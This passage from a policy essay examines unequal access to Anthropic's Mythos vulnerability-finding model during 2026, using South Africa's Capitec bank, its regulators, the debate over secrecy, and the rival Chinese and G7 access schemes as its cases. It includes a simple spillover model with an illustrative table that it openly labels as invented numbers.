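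By September, companies that wanted to join the government's "trusted partner" programme could not tell how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the programme as one of the most sought-after in corporate America and found its criteria unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. Applicants can't collect the right evidence for a test they haven't seen, so an unpublished standard favours companies that already have contacts in Washington. Anthropic's choices for Glasswing had also been hard to predict, but in October the company published its three vetting tiers and the evidence each requires.

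Foreign governments were also losing access to independent information about the models. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. In April, AISI's assessment had been the best independent evidence for governments that could not test Mythos themselves. Without an AISI assessment of Mythos 5.1, those governments have to rely on what the company selling the model or the American government tells them.

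Most of the later steps widened access, though Americans often came first. OpenAI's $1 billion in credits started with defenders in the United States. Anthropic offers the November version of Mythos for government work to American public-sector teams. It runs on Amazon infrastructure operated by US citizens, which agencies that handle sensitive military data need. But by December a vetted volunteer in Kampala could apply to use Mythos for defensive work, which would have been very unlikely in April.

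### What happened to Capitec

Capitec's chief executive, Graham Lee, told TechCentral on 22 April that the bank had formally applied for early access, had cleared a first hurdle with Amazon Web Services and was talking directly to Anthropic. Lee was most worried that the model could find several weaknesses that "play into each other" and then automate an attack that combined them. Lee said banks once had months to fix a newly discovered flaw, later had weeks, and that the time was still shrinking.

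Lee did not want Anthropic to release the model to everyone and called it "a very good thing" that defenders had got it before the rest of the world. Standard Bank, a larger rival by assets, also supported the restriction and relied on outside security firms that were testing such tools. Two of the banks with the most reason to complain about Glasswing therefore accepted the reasoning behind it, and one of them only wanted to be counted as a defender.

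No decision by Anthropic to accept or refuse Capitec seems to have become public. South Africa is not on the Financial Times' list, and the bank falls well short of the 100 million people that Anthropic had in mind for most partners. The South African site MyBroadband reported that most South African firms had no early access, in an article that the security vendor INETCO reposted.

Capitec's likeliest obstacles were its country and its size by Anthropic's global measure. The usual grounds for refusal fit it poorly, since it could pay, could easily prove its identity, and had staff who could have acted on the results. This suggests that better paperwork would not have helped.

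The bank still had other tools. Claude Security already ran on Opus 4.8, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. Bizcommunity's *One step ahead* reported in September that Capitec's own AI defences had blocked R699 million in potential losses. Those defences stop scams against customers but don't look for holes in the bank's software.

From 21 August, Capitec could have used Mythos 5 to scan its code through Claude Security if it had an Enterprise plan, and from October it could apply for one of the vetting tiers. It's unclear whether it did either. Glasswing's partners had started four and a half months before 21 August. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in August, a downloadable model that Anthropic's researchers ranked with Mythos Preview. JPMorgan Chase therefore had more than four months to repair its systems before criminals could download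 a comparable model, while a bank in Capitec's position had almost no head start.

### The South African Reserve Bank's response

In April the South African Reserve Bank, which supervises Capitec, told TechCentral only that it was "monitoring developments related to Anthropic". In May Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries and central banks, on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) noted that the Reserve Bank's governor, Lesetja Kganyago, sits on that board. Such a briefing helps a regulator understand the danger, but it doesn't identify the weaknesses in an individual bank's payment system.

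Fundi Tshazibana, a deputy governor, spoke of a "Mythos moment" in a speech in Johannesburg. The African Mirror's *South Africa’s financial regulator sounds the alarm on AI* reports that Tshazibana's first concern was that banks everywhere depend on a handful of AI providers, so one failure could hit many banks at once. The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a small example of this risk.

This concern conflicts with the demand for access, because each South African bank that Anthropic admits becomes a little more dependent on the company. As with free credits, this dependence matters much less for one-off repairs than for daily work such as approving loans. A regulator could therefore reasonably encourage banks to use foreign models for security reviews while limiting the use of those models in daily operations.

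The Reserve Bank has responded mainly with regulation. Its supervisory arm, the Prudential Authority, has introduced standards on cyber security, cloud computing and storing data abroad, and has carried out its first national survey of AI in finance (Malinga, 2026, *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus*). In October the insurer and bank Discovery moved cybercrime to the top of its list of risks, warning that frontier models were speeding up attacks that could outpace its defences (McLeod, 2026, *Discovery ranks cybercrime as its top risk, citing frontier AI*). In December the regulators asked for public comment on AI in finance, including whether firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*) and whether the rules should be tougher (Whitehead, 2026, *South African Financial Regulators Open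 Consultation on AI in Banking and Insurance*).

Tshazibana did not expect formal rules before early 2027, at least nine months after Mythos Preview appeared. Rules may make banks more careful, but they don't give them better tools. The Reserve Bank could also help by vouching for smaller banks that foreign reviewers don't know, since it already supervises them. Nobody doubts Capitec's identity, so to help Capitec the Reserve Bank would have had to argue with Anthropic about the 100 million.

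### The critics and the case for secrecy

Critics mainly object to who decides. In April a private company chose which banks, utilities and countries would learn of their own weaknesses first. From June one government also took part, but a bank customer in Durban has no vote over either of them. Modern Diplomacy describes two problems: unequal preparedness, since a few countries get the warnings and the tests, and unequal representation, since most countries have no say in what counts as an acceptable risk. It proposes that developing countries build a shared early-warning system for banking, energy and other critical sectors. They could start without anyone's permission, but they would have more to share if at least one member could use the strongest models.

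Rich countries also had concerns about access. GARP, an association of risk managers, quoted a senior US Federal Reserve official as saying that banks of all sizes were concerned about it. British banks were still waiting for access at the end of May. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all institutions should be able to use Mythos, according to Retail Banker International.

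Supporters of the restriction reply that secrecy protects everyone who runs unrepaired software, including people in countries with no access. This is a good answer to a demand for public release but a poor one to Capitec, which was asking for one more place on a list of about 200. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting criminals use its access in a given year. With 200 members, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and adding Capitec would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 2,000 members, the chance would be 86%. The secrecy argument therefore supports widening access gradually and offering services that share findings without giving access to the model. It doesn't explain why an entire continent should be missing from the first 200.

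Secrecy is also temporary. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. GLM-5.3 came out less than three months later.

### Whether the repairs reach everyone else

The other reply is that outsiders don't need the model, because insiders use it to repair software that everybody shares. There is evidence for this. Mozilla's 271 repairs go to every Firefox user who updates, wherever they live. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it says most of the organisations it added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond their own.

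How much protection spreads this way depends on three shares. Let *s* be the share of an organisation's flaws that are in shared software, *f* the share of those that the makers repair before attackers catch up, and *i* the share of the repairs that the organisation installs in time. The share of all its flaws that other people's access closes is then

$$P = s \times f \times i$$

These numbers are invented for a large bank that writes much of its own software and a clinic with one laptop.

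| | Large bank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in shared software (*s*) | 50% | 95% |
| Repaired by the makers in time (*f*) | 70% | 70% |
| Installed in time (*i*) | 80% | 40% |
| Closed without any access of its own (*P*) | 28% | 27% |

The clinic and the bank close almost the same share of their flaws, but they need different remedies. The clinic installs too few repairs. If automatic updates raised its share of installed repairs to 80%, it would close 53% of its flaws without access to Mythos. The bank already installs most repairs, but half its flaws are in code that no one else will scan. If it got access to Mythos and repaired 60% of those flaws, the total share it closes would rise from 28% to 58%. These percentages don't directly measure safety, because an attacker may need only one open flaw.

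The bank's weakest points may also lie in the connections between programs. The combined weaknesses that worried Lee can arise where a vendor's product connects to the bank's own system, and the vendor's engineers see only their own side. INETCO's article describes an April data breach at Adumo, a South African payment processor, that involved an outside application connected to its system. Fixing shared software doesn't reliably fix problems like that.

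The June figures for *f* were not encouraging. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and the company estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%, according to CyberScoop. If the reviewers had started when Glasswing began eight weeks earlier, they were checking about 220 a week, and the remaining 4,450 would have taken them until late October, after GLM-5.3 came out in August. The reviewers may have started later or sped up afterwards, but someone still has to write, test and publish a repair for each confirmed flaw.

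Others noticed the same bottleneck early. In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* that one industry veteran saw repairing flaws, not finding them, as the real problem. An ENISA spokesperson told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing repairs could become "structurally inadequate". Anthropic agreed, and said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

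The spillover argument is therefore strong for people who use mainstream software that updates itself, and weaker for those who rely more on old servers, slow vendors or home-made systems. Clinics and households can expect other people's access to protect them a good deal, while a bank like Capitec can expect much less protection.

### China's offer and the G7's trusted partners

On 17 June, five days after the American order, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. The G7 countries were then finishing a summit in France, where they had discussed their trusted-partner framework for American models. Stan (2026) contrasts the two approaches in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* and describes cheap or free Chinese models as part of Beijing's offer.

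The G7 idea would make the pattern of the Glasswing list a policy. That might be an improvement if the members published the conditions for access and let any country apply, since applicants in 2026 mostly had to guess what they were. It would be worse if "trusted" just meant allied. Five of the seven members are on the Financial Times' list and the United States runs the system, so the countries discussing the rules already had most of the access.

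The Chinese offer could not have replaced Mythos in June, because the best Chinese open-weight model for hacking at the time, GLM-5.2, was about as capable as American models from February. By September, GLM-5.3 had made the offer far more valuable to a bank with its own servers, but also to gangs that target the countries China was courting.

Joining a Chinese-led organisation might give poorer countries the voice that Modern Diplomacy says they lack, depending on how much Beijing lets them decide. A bank could also use both the American and Chinese systems, which Stan's article presents as separate. Capitec, for example, could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines and still apply to use Mythos 5.2, so if either supplier cut it off, it would have the other. That may be the most practical arrangement for South African regulators worried about depending on a few providers.
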